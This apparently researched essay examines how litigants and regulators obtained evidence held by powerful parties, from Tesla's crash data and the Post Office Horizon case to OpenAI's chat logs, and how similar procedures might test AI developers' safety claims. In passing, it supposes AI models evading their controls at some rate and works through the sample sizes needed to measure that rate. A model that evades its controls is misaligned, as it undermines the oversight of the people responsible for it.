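The plaintiffs wanted the detailed record that the car's computer makes around a collision, and Tesla said it could not find one. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working with the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The recovered files showed that the car had sent the record to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla denied hiding anything, and its lawyers called its handling of the data clumsy.

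On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict concerns one crash and does not establish how often Autopilot fails. But the evidence that Tesla had received the data would remain even if an appeals court reduced the damages or ordered a new trial.

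The plaintiffs could check Tesla's answer because their expert could examine the car's computer. If the developer of a closed AI model says that a log no longer exists, an outside challenger normally has no second copy to check.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

From 1999, Britain's Post Office ran its branches on an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, and for years it maintained that the system was robust and that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. About 550 people sued in *Bates v Post Office*.

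Fujitsu's support staff kept a "known error log" of faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted disclosing it, arguing among other things that the log was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. After the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, got access to the log, he used it and Fujitsu's internal incident reports to look for bugs that had changed the figures in branch accounts.

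The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, estimated statistically how much money bugs were likely to have cost an average branch, and concluded that they could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. He assumed, among other things, that the records of known bugs gave a good idea of how many there were. In his judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser criticised Worden's assumptions and largely preferred Coyne's evidence. He found that bugs had repeatedly caused discrepancies in branch accounts, that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

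Worden's argument resembles the one Idaho's officials made about average budgets. Both may be relevant to whether a system works well overall, but neither shows whether it worked for a particular person. A developer's overall figure for how often its model evades controls has the same limitation.

The Post Office settled for £57.75 million days before Fraser published his judgment, and most of the money went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Without that judgment, the case would have ended with no public findings about the software. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute.

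The Post Office's prosecutions had been easier to win because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984 to 1999, prosecutors had to show that it was. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome and thought that a defendant could raise any real doubt. Subpostmasters rarely could, because the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's log. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on reforming the presumption, but this did not change the rule. Changing it would take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a higher court.

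### The privatization of proof

The subpostmasters had to raise a doubt about Horizon to justify asking for its error log, but they needed the log to raise that doubt. Cen and colleagues found the same Catch-22 in disputes ranging from hiring software to the 24 TrueAllele proceedings. They call the result the privatization of proof, in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access that only the evidence would supply.

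The problem can begin before discovery, since the facts a complaint needs to survive a motion to dismiss may be in the defendant's files. Dividing discovery into stages can prolong the problem. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that software State Farm uses leads to slower and more demanding treatment of Black customers' claims. The court limited the first stage to finding out which tools the company used. State Farm identified nearly two dozen, but its lawyers objected to questions about how they worked and whether anyone had tested them for racial bias. The company then argued that the evidence so far showed the case could not proceed as a class action. In June 2025 the judge disagreed and ordered the second stage to go ahead.

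Even a plaintiff who wins access may find that the evidence is gone. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and from October 2013 to August 2015 the system decided cases without human involvement. Someone who failed to answer an online questionnaire within ten days could face an automatic fraud finding, a penalty of up to four times the benefits received, and wage deductions. The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 of the findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

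In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against the contractors who built MiDAS, the court ordered the agency to produce documents about the system's decision rules and the contractors' emails. The agency had voluntarily handed over only 11 emails and for eight months had not complied with the wider request. It then disclosed that several contractor employees' mailboxes had been deleted, some before any lawsuit began and others after the agency had been told to preserve evidence. The court allowed a deposition about when and why the mailboxes were deleted and whether the messages could be recovered. Four plaintiffs eventually settled for $180,000.

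Sometimes a company says the evidence never existed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that the screening tools of the software company Workday discriminate by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's systems and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. His lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to test one of the tools for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that there was no such data.

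Workday had published an AI fact sheet saying it had run statistical tests for bias on that same tool. Mobley's lawyers pointed to the contradiction, but the judge accepted Workday's answer. Workday also claimed legal privilege over internal audits because its lawyers had directed them, and said it no longer had access to the data used in one of them. It said that records of who had applied and who had been rejected belonged to the employers who used its software, but the employers told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday.

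Mobley's case was still in discovery when Cen and colleagues described it, so later orders may fill some of these gaps. It already suggests that a system card may not be enough to get access, because a judge may accept a developer's statement that it has nothing to hand over even if the card mentions a test. Cen and colleagues also worry that accepting such statements gives companies a reason not to test.

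Plaintiffs have sometimes avoided this problem by suing over a promise instead of the software's accuracy. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients' families allege that an insurer used an algorithm to deny care, although its policy documents said that doctors and other clinical staff would make the decisions. The court refused to order disclosure of the algorithm's source code and data. It did order the release of documents about why the company had built the algorithm and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment, which are relevant to whether the insurer broke its promise. Someone challenging an AI developer's statement that it follows its own safety policy might succeed with a similarly limited request.

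Another answer is to require defendants to disclose key facts before they can ask a court to dismiss a case. Cen and colleagues cite a proposal for this by the legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Geoffrey Miller. The requirement would help most where the disputed fact is simple and the company already knows it, such as whether a particular test took place.

### Seven advantages the developer has

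Arguments about access usually concern the model itself, its source code or its training data. Cen and colleagues identify seven sources of asymmetry between the two sides and argue that the last three in the table deserve more attention. The examples come from the cases above.

| Source of asymmetry | What the stronger side has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The system itself, and the ability to run it on new inputs | Workday customised its tools for each employer, so Mobley would need to examine many versions |
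| Data | Training data, test sets and human feedback | Houston's expert lacked the other teachers' data |
| Documentation | Records of how and why people designed the system | The contractors who built MiDAS called its decision rules trade secrets |
| Logs | Records of what the system did in use | Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults |
| Expertise | People who understand the technology well enough to ask precise questions | The court in *Cahoo* barred the plaintiffs' expert because they had not followed the rules for disclosing his evidence |
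| Compute | Enough processing power to repeat tests or train a comparable model | Houston's district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher to correct one score |
| Infrastructure | Software and equipment that make the other material usable | Michigan's agency proposed printing MiDAS records screen by screen and scanning them |

The last example comes from a dispute over about 44,000 claimants' records. Lawyers for the other side said a single database query could extract the same information. The judge could not tell who was right without hearing from technical staff, but held that the party in control of the data could not use its superior knowledge to obstruct discovery.

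Cen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff with limited access to a model might manage with detailed documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests. This matters for frontier models because their developers have good reasons to keep the weights on their own servers.

These procedures are of little use to a plaintiff without money. By March 2016 the lawyers in the Idaho case had earned $400,234 in fees for four years' work, not counting the motions then before the judge. The state had to pay because a civil rights statute allows courts to shift that cost to the losing side, but most American plaintiffs pay their own lawyers even when they win. In the Toyota litigation, Barr worked with three other engineers from his firm for a year and a half. A lawsuit over a false safety claim would need either damages large enough to attract that much investment or a public body willing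 to fund it.

### What reported cases leave out

All five institutions gave assurances that turned out to be wrong, incomplete or impossible to check. Like the criminal cases, these cases don't show that most such assurances are false, because lawyers sue when something has already gone wrong, and researchers then study the cases that journalists and other lawyers have made famous.

Cen and colleagues report that they started with cases they already knew or found in a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and used AI search tools to find more. They could not draw a random sample because no list of these disputes exists. Judges often settle arguments about access in short interim orders that are hard to find among hundreds of other filings, and state court records are scattered. As a result, nobody can say how often courts grant a well-supported request for access to software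 in civil cases.

Settlements remove more of the evidence. The first of the Michigan lawsuits, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in 2017 when the state agreed to stop automated fraud findings and review past cases. This was good for the people affected, but it meant the plaintiffs never got full access to the system. The worst problems may be the least likely to appear in case reports, because companies have the strongest reason to settle those cases. A company may also settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more, so a settlement alone does not show that the software was at fault.

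Many disputes never become lawsuits. A rejected job applicant may not know that a program screened her, and a person with a small loss may not find a lawyer. Many false statements about an AI model's safety would also never reach a court, because they injure nobody until something fails.

It is also hard to know what would have come out without discovery. The most damaging fact about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, came from the state's auditor general, not discovery. No individual claimant could have calculated it, because that required access to thousands of other people's files. The federal appeals court in *Cahoo* then relied on the auditor's figure when considering whether the system had violated the claimants' rights.

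## Public hearings where outsiders questioned official experts

In the civil cases, most of the people who saw a company's records had already been harmed or were about to be. A few American agencies have let outsiders question experts without first proving an injury, usually because a company needed the agency's permission to sell a product or run a plant. The longest of these hearings was about whether water would reach an overheating reactor in time.

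### The emergency-cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In early 1971 engineers in Idaho tried this on a small model with an electrically heated core. According to *Seventies*, a history of reactor safety research, steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90% of it ran out through the simulated break without touching the core. The model was arguably a poor copy of a power reactor, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had few other tests to rely on. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim limits for cooling systems in June, hoping to settle the question quickly and quietly.

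Opponents kept raising the cooling question in the licensing cases of individual plants. A 1974 appeals court opinion, available on Justia, describes how the licensing board handled 31 safety objections at one plant. The board rejected 17, set one for a hearing, and treated ten as attacks on the AEC's own rules or cooling criteria, which it had no power to decide by itself. The opponents gave up the other three. The AEC then moved the cooling question into a single national hearing.

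That hearing opened on January 27, 1972, and ended in July 1973. It took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the AEC's final rule in the Federal Register. Four reactor manufacturers and a group of electric utilities faced about 60 citizens' groups and individuals, who had combined as the Consolidated National Intervenors. The AEC's regulatory staff defended the interim limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists gave the intervenors technical help, mainly through the economist Daniel Ford and the physicist Henry Kendall. In *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, Ford and Kendall (1974) point out that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees, but they still call the hearing a watershed because the public had never before been able to examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

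The AEC had announced a "legislative-type" hearing, at which witnesses usually just make statements, but it allowed participants to question each other's witnesses. The questioning revealed disagreement within the AEC. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of its regulatory staff, had advised against the interim limits because they thought nobody could yet predict how the cooling systems would perform. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, named colleagues who shared his doubts.

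Some of this was already known. *Seventies* notes that scientists at the national laboratories shared some of the critics' reservations before the hearing, and reporters at the magazine *Science* published allegations that AEC managers had diverted money from water-reactor safety to a newer type of reactor. The hearing added testimony from named engineers, which the AEC had to answer in public.

The final rule of December 1973 also lowered the maximum calculated temperature allowed for the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, from the interim rule's 2300°F to 2200°F. It added a limit on oxidation and required engineers' calculations to account for the tubes swelling and bursting.

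The origin of the oxidation limit shows that experimental evidence mattered. Hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and it may then shatter when cold water hits it or when it is knocked later. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the limit to Hobson, an Oak Ridge researcher who heated pieces of tube in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and squashed the rings. At about 275°F, a ring lost all its flexibility once brittle layers made up roughly 44% of the original wall. The AEC's staff first proposed 44% as the limit, then replaced it with a simpler and slightly stricter one, under which the oxygen absorbed must not be enough to turn more than 17% of the wall into oxide.

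The numbers came from laboratory work that Oak Ridge had entered into the record, and nobody can say how much the intervenors' questions affected them. The commissioners also had to choose between two kinds of test. Unclamped tubes survived simple quenching tests well, which suggested that looser limits might be safe. The commissioners called those results reassuring but would not rely on them, because fuel rods in a real core are held in place and nobody could calculate all the stresses. Japanese researchers later clamped tubes at both ends before quenching them, and Hache and Chung conclude that this work and a French test supported the commissioners' caution.

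The hearing could not settle whether emergency cooling would work. That question required experiments at a scaled-down reactor in Idaho, which ran its first nuclear-heated test of a large pipe break in December 1978. *Seventies* reports that those experiments showed the required calculations to be conservative, so the worst fears of 1971 were probably too pessimistic. But the AEC had delayed the Idaho project for years, and spending on water-reactor safety rose sharply during and after the hearing. In 1974 Congress split the AEC into a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a research agency. *Seventies* calls this the final fallout of the cooling controversy, though President Nixon already wanted a new energy research agency for other reasons.

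### How an outsider enters a nuclear case today

A person who wants to contest a reactor licence must first show standing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission follows the courts' test of injury, cause and remedy, but presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor meets that test. This presumption has no obvious equivalent for an AI model, whose failures could hurt people anywhere.

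She must also submit at least one admissible contention, which is a specific objection to the application. She has to identify the disputed part of the application, explain why it is wrong, support the objection with facts or expert opinion, and show that the dispute matters to a decision the NRC has to make. A general complaint that the company's safety analysis is untrustworthy would fail, as would a challenge to the NRC's regulations unless she obtained a waiver.

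This threshold is demanding, but one NRC procedure makes it easier to meet. As of early 2026, the NRC's hearing notices typically gave outsiders ten days to request sensitive documents they needed to write a contention. The staff asked whether the person was likely to have standing and why she needed the documents. For safeguards information, such as details of how guards protect a plant, she also had to pass a background check and have enough technical knowledge to use it. Once she got access, she had 25 days to file contentions based on what she read. She did not have to show that something was wrong before seeing the documents, a requirement that defeated many of the requests for source code. An AI hearing could use the same sequence for test records that contain details about weapons.

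The questioning has become much more restricted since 1973. Until 2004, people contesting a reactor licence could generally use discovery and cross-examination much as they would in a trial. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) replaced this in most cases with a less formal procedure to make hearings "more effective and efficient". The parties exchange relevant documents automatically, but federal regulations (eCFR) bar them from demanding depositions or further documents. The judges ask the questions, and a party that wants to cross-examine a witness has to file a motion with a written plan. A federal appeals court upheld the change in 2004.

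In economic models of neutral investigation, judges can question witnesses as effectively as lawyers, but they have to think of the right question. The 2004 rules kept the older trial format for some disputes about past events, where an eyewitness's credibility or someone's motive is at issue. An AI hearing that drew the same distinction would reserve cross-examination for claims about conduct, such as whether a manager overruled the safety team, and leave most arguments over test design to the panel.

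The NRC has been cutting back further. In late 2025, without inviting comment, it revised its rule on which documents the public may inspect (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, 2025). In April 2026 it limited the references to hearings in several licensing regulations to contested hearings (NRC, 2026). A larger proposal, published on March 3, would impose strict deadlines, reduce the duty to exchange documents and require challengers to set out more of their case at the start. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) interprets the proposal as leaving the tests for standing and contentions largely unchanged but changing the time allowed to meet them. That could still keep people out, because a volunteer group may need longer than a company to find an expert.

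Another firm, Orrick, supports the proposal. Its *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that hearings stayed slow, formal and expensive even after 2004, and that their problems often had little to do with any real safety issue. If so, limiting cross-examination in 2004 did not end the delays.

### A court for scientific facts

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, thought that public hearings mixed up questions of fact, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, with questions of policy, such as whether to ban it, which also depend on what people value. In 1967 he proposed a separate institution to decide only the questions of fact. Scientists on each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the outcome. The panel would publish its findings and leave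 policy decisions to elected officials.

A White House advisory group set up a task force to develop the idea of a science court. *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) recommended a series of trials. Physics Today (1976) had reported in May that the three men had not yet decided how much of the procedure should be in writing or chosen an issue for the first trial.

In 1977, Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. Two electricity cooperatives were building the line across the state from a power station in North Dakota, and farmers along the route were obstructing the surveyors. The farmers were worried about health effects, but they also objected to losing land for a line they thought unnecessary, and they wanted the court to consider those objections too. The cooperatives already had their permits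 and did not want to reopen the decision. The two sides never agreed on terms, so the court never met, and the cooperatives finished the line.

No federal agency ran the trials either. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, since choosing which facts to examine is itself a value judgment. Others feared that a panel's verdict would carry more authority than the evidence justified, or that an adversarial format would make scientists seem to disagree more than they did. The Minnesota attempt also failed for the simpler reason that the cooperatives could build without a verdict, and a voluntary court needs both sides to prefer its verdict to their current position.

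Disputes over AI thresholds would revive the argument about facts and values. Scientists could rule on how well people performed in a biology trial with a model's help, but deciding how much help is too much is a value judgment, which developers currently make themselves when they set the threshold.

### The aspartame board

Donald Kennedy of the task force became head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1977, and the FDA soon held something close to a science court. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied brain damage in animals, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, had objected to the FDA's 1974 approval of the sweetener aspartame. They gave up their right to a formal hearing before a judge in return for a public board of inquiry of three outside scientists.

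*Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the FDA chose the three panel members. The objectors, the manufacturer G.D. Searle and the FDA's food bureau each nominated five people, and the acting commissioner picked one from each list. This method would be workable for a dispute over a closed model, where nearly every candidate has ties to one side or the other.

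Before the board could meet, FDA investigators found problems in Searle's laboratory records. The agency suspended the approval, and auditors spent more than two years checking 15 studies. They concluded that the studies were authentic. The delay helped the objectors because Olney, while preparing his case in 1978, went through the FDA's files and found a study in which 12 of 320 rats fed aspartame had brain tumours, compared with none of the 120 control rats. Kennedy agreed to add tumours to the agenda.

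The board heard three days of evidence in early 1980. It rejected the objection about brain damage but decided that Searle had not ruled out tumours, and in October it withdrew the approval pending more animal tests. Part of its reasoning was weak. By then pathologists had counted one tumour in the control group of Olney's study and 4, 1, 5 and 2 in the groups fed aspartame, from the lowest dose to the highest, which shows no clear pattern. The board combined the two lower-dose groups and the two higher-dose groups, and the resulting totals of 5 and 7 made tumours appear to rise with the dose. It also wrote that two rats with tumours had died at 8 and 16 weeks of age, when they had died in about the 69th and 76th weeks.

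In their written replies, Searle and the food bureau corrected the mistake about the rats. Carefully chosen neutral experts had made a basic factual error that interested parties caught, so a panel for AI claims should probably send its findings to both sides before making them final.

The new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, then had to decide whether to uphold the board. Five members of an internal panel reviewed the tumour question for him, and three were not convinced that aspartame was safe. UPI (1987) reported that one, the statistician Satya Dubey, had written in a memo that the tumour data were "worrisome". The panel's statisticians calculated that Searle's studies had only a 27.9% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in tumours. Other members replied that very large doses made up for the small number of rats.

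Hayes overruled the board in July 1981, less than three months after taking office. In FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), he reasoned that the tumour rate in Searle's control rats, about 2%, matched the 2.2% that the National Cancer Institute had found in the same strain, and that a fair comparison within each study showed no effect. He also cited a new Japanese study, which nobody at the hearing had been able to question.

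The law put the burden of proof on Searle, and Hayes acknowledged that a product in the "grey area" between proven safe and proven unsafe might need more testing. Hayes's advisers were split, so another commissioner could have found that aspartame was in that area. If AI developers bore the burden of proof, the outcome would likewise depend heavily on who decided whether they had met it.

GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed Commissioner Hayes to approve aspartame. Its auditors interviewed two of the three board members in 1986. One welcomed Hayes's decision. The chairman, Walle Nauta, still thought the board had been right to ask for more proof, but saw no reason to withdraw aspartame. GAO did not try to determine whether aspartame is safe, and the two members' views do not establish it either way.

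The board had refused to examine how well Searle carried out its studies. Turner wanted it to do so, and produced a photograph of animal feed containing large lumps of a test chemical, which the rats might have eaten around. The board answered that its job was to interpret the data, and that the auditors had already dealt with the conduct of the studies. Hayes later wrote that the photograph showed feed used for another purpose. A similar limit would be more damaging for AI, because many doubts about a safety test concern how the developer ran it, including which model version it used and how many attempts it made.

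### California's case against Tesla's marketing

In the most recent of these cases, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses Tesla to make and sell cars in the state, accused the company in November 2023 of misleading advertising. Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that require a driver's constant attention. Unlike the families suing in *Benavides*, the agency did not have to show that the advertising had caused a crash.

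Judge Juliet Cox, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, held five days of hearings in Oakland in July 2025, according to Liedtke's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*. Tesla argued that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had known about the product names for years, and about Autopilot since 2014. Cox found the marketing misleading and unlawful. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes her as writing that Tesla followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

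She proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted her findings in December but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licence.

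The central question was whether Tesla's public claims matched what its cars could do, and the DMV could answer much of it without the company's crash data. A regulator could similarly challenge an AI developer that promised more in a product's name or advertising than its system card supported. This method would not help test a figure that might be false but that only the developer can check. The remedy also changed only what Tesla called its system, not how the system worked.

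### What the hearings cost in time

| Proceeding | Days of hearing | Time to the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling | 125 | 25 months from the notice of the hearing |
| Aspartame | 3 | Almost seven years from the objections, or about 18 months from the hearing |
| Tesla's marketing | 5 | 25 months from the DMV's accusations |
| Contested reactor licence with an 18-month staff review | Varies | Up to 27 months from the notice, or 8 to 9 under the 2026 proposal |

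The hearings themselves cause little of the delay. The aspartame case took seven years but included three days of testimony. Much of the time went to auditing the studies and agreeing on the questions. The direct expense can also be modest. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save $9 million a year across all its contested licensing cases.

A long proceeding is a greater burden when the product is held back until it ends. Aspartame stayed off the market until Hayes ruled. The country's reactors could stay open during the cooling hearing because interim limits applied, though those limits could force some plants to run at lower power. Tesla kept selling cars throughout its case.

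Even the NRC's proposed eight or nine months would be too slow for hearings on individual AI models, because developers replace them so quickly. A hearing on a standard that applies to many models could stay useful for longer. In 2001, Hache and Chung still described the 1973 cladding limits as current, though they had gone back to the old records because manufacturers were introducing new alloys and keeping fuel in reactors longer. A hearing on an AI standard might decide what test result would show that a model can replace a weapons specialist. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had left this unclear. That standard would probably need revising sooner than the cladding limits, since a new model can differ from the last one far more than one zirconium alloy differs from another.

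The cooling hearing also had witnesses that an AI hearing might lack. Rosen and Colmar worked for the government and Rittenhouse worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, so the AEC could hardly keep them from testifying, whereas the people who know most about a closed model's tests work for the company that sells it. An agency would need the power to summon them, and they would need protection from being fired for what they said.

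## Court orders that open secret material to a few people

Companies that refuse to hand over records usually argue that disclosure would help their competitors or expose their customers' private information. An American judge can often address this objection with a protective order, which lets a few people see the material under strict conditions. The two sides' lawyers negotiate most of the conditions, and the judge approves them.

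### How a protective order works

John Grisham and other authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their books to train AI models. In that case, the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) sorts secret material into three tiers. "Confidential" is the lowest. "Attorneys' eyes only" is for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder limits could not prevent. Source code must meet the same standard but has its own tier, which adds physical restrictions. The company that hands over a document chooses its label. The other side can object, and if a week of talks fails, the judge decides.

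Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may see the source code, so Grisham can't read it himself. In the related newspaper cases, the *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) also gives some access to designated in-house lawyers.

The experts read the code on a computer with no network connection, at the company's offices, its lawyers' offices or another agreed place. They must give five business days' notice and leave their phones outside. They can search the code, ask for extra review software and type notes, but may not copy any code into the notes. The company may watch from outside the room to check for copying. The experts can print up to 50 consecutive pages, which they must keep locked up and may move only by hand or courier. These terms are much looser than the ones the New Jersey court refused in *Pickett*.

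Training data needs different rules, because nobody can read it all. In the newspaper cases, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) covers data that Microsoft holds. Inspectors show photo identification and sign a log every day. With notice, they can run searches around the clock. They may not copy the data, but they may write down statistics such as the number of matches. Someone checking a developer's figure for how often its model misbehaves would mostly need such counts. In a lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, the *Dow Jones v Perplexity Source Code Protocol* (2026) has a separate secrecy label for "inspection data".

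A company can usually vet the other side's experts before they see its secret material. The model order for patent cases in northern California requires experts to name everyone who has paid them for work in their field over the past five years. It also excludes past and current employees of either party or its competitors. In a case against Anthropic, that would exclude anyone who had ever worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An optional clause stops anyone who has seen technical secrets from helping to draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends, and some orders also restrict work on competing products. These limits on later work could deter researchers who hope to join an AI company.

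A judge can fine someone who breaks a protective order, hold them in contempt or bar them from the case. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that such an order may stop a newspaper from publishing what it learned through discovery. A protective order could therefore prevent the New York Times from reporting on OpenAI records it obtained in a lawsuit.

A document is harder to keep secret once a party files it to support an argument, because the public then has a presumptive right to see it and a judge has to decide whether to seal it. The terms in the authors' case do not entitle anyone to file under seal. In September 2026, as the main briefs came due in the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein issued a separate order on which passages the parties could redact (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing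 for summary judgment commences*, 2026).

### The New York Times and OpenAI's records

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to know how much of their work was in the training data and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. Answering these copyright questions takes the same kinds of records as checking a safety claim. OpenAI had also publicly described its model's behaviour, calling the repetition of training text "a rare bug", and nobody could check how rare it was without the company's logs.

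The fullest account of what followed is the July 2026 brief in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) ask the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing discovery. The brief is one side's argument, and OpenAI disputes much of it.

In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, agreed. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a California court adopted a similar arrangement for authors suing there.

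The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. By then they had spent more than 150 hours on the searches, according to Cen and colleagues. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that they should not have been using for storage. OpenAI maintains that no data was lost and that the publishers only had to run the searches again.

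Whoever was at fault, the publishers' work was on a machine their opponent controlled. An inspection protocol could require automatic backups that neither side can delete. The parties eventually agreed that OpenAI itself would search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues point out that this method can miss paraphrases and articles that other websites have republished.

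The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which OpenAI was deleting. In January 2025 they asked for an order to preserve the logs containing their content. OpenAI said it could not pick those out. In May, Judge Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI called the order sweeping and invasive. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) quotes Wang as replying that it was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. In October the parties agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve the logs, with some exceptions, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

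This order affected many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A challenger in a safety case could affect fewer people by asking early for a narrower order, such as one covering only conversations that the developer's own monitors had flagged. But an order like that would not preserve conversations where the monitors missed a failure.

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million. OpenAI spent more than two months removing personal details from the sample, then objected to handing over all of it. It proposed to search the conversations itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) argued in a memorandum to the court that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy objection a pretext.

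Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, reasoning that the protective order and the removal of personal details protected users adequately. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers could not have found anything those terms missed.

How large a sample a challenger needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. In the dispute over sampling, OpenAI relied on a standard formula that a California judge had used in a case against Anthropic:

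sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the share of conversations that show the behaviour, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose a model evades its controls in 0.01% of conversations and a challenger wants to measure that rate to within a tenth of its value. She would need about 3.8 million conversations, so 20 million would be plenty. To measure a failure that occurs once in a million conversations with the same relative precision, she would need about 384 million. A sample of 20 million would contain only about 20 examples, enough to show that the failure happens but too few to measure its rate that precisely.

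A large sample can still mislead if the missing records differ from the rest. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI's continuing deletions removed more than a million of the sampled conversations, and OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Elsewhere in their brief, they say more than two million were replaced, which seems higher than those figures support. Their expert concluded that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. If 5% of the logs in a safety case were missing, and violations were 20 times as common in those logs as in the rest, the true violation rate would be almost twice the rate in the sample.

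OpenAI delivered the conversations in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, shortly before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers had first asked for output records in May 2024, so getting a usable sample took about 20 months. They complain in their brief that some of the remaining redactions hid their own names and web addresses.

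In January 2026, the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, an engineer OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf about Project Giraffe, its internal work on the repetition of training text. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re*, found that OpenAI had not prepared him properly. He had prepared for between two and five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang allowed another three and a half hours of questioning and postponed deciding whether to punish OpenAI.

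The publishers say this second session, in April, exposed facts that OpenAI had concealed for two years. They say that by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, OpenAI had compiled 78 million conversations with personal details removed, and that it had tools to search them. Yet in 2025 Monaco had sworn that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content.

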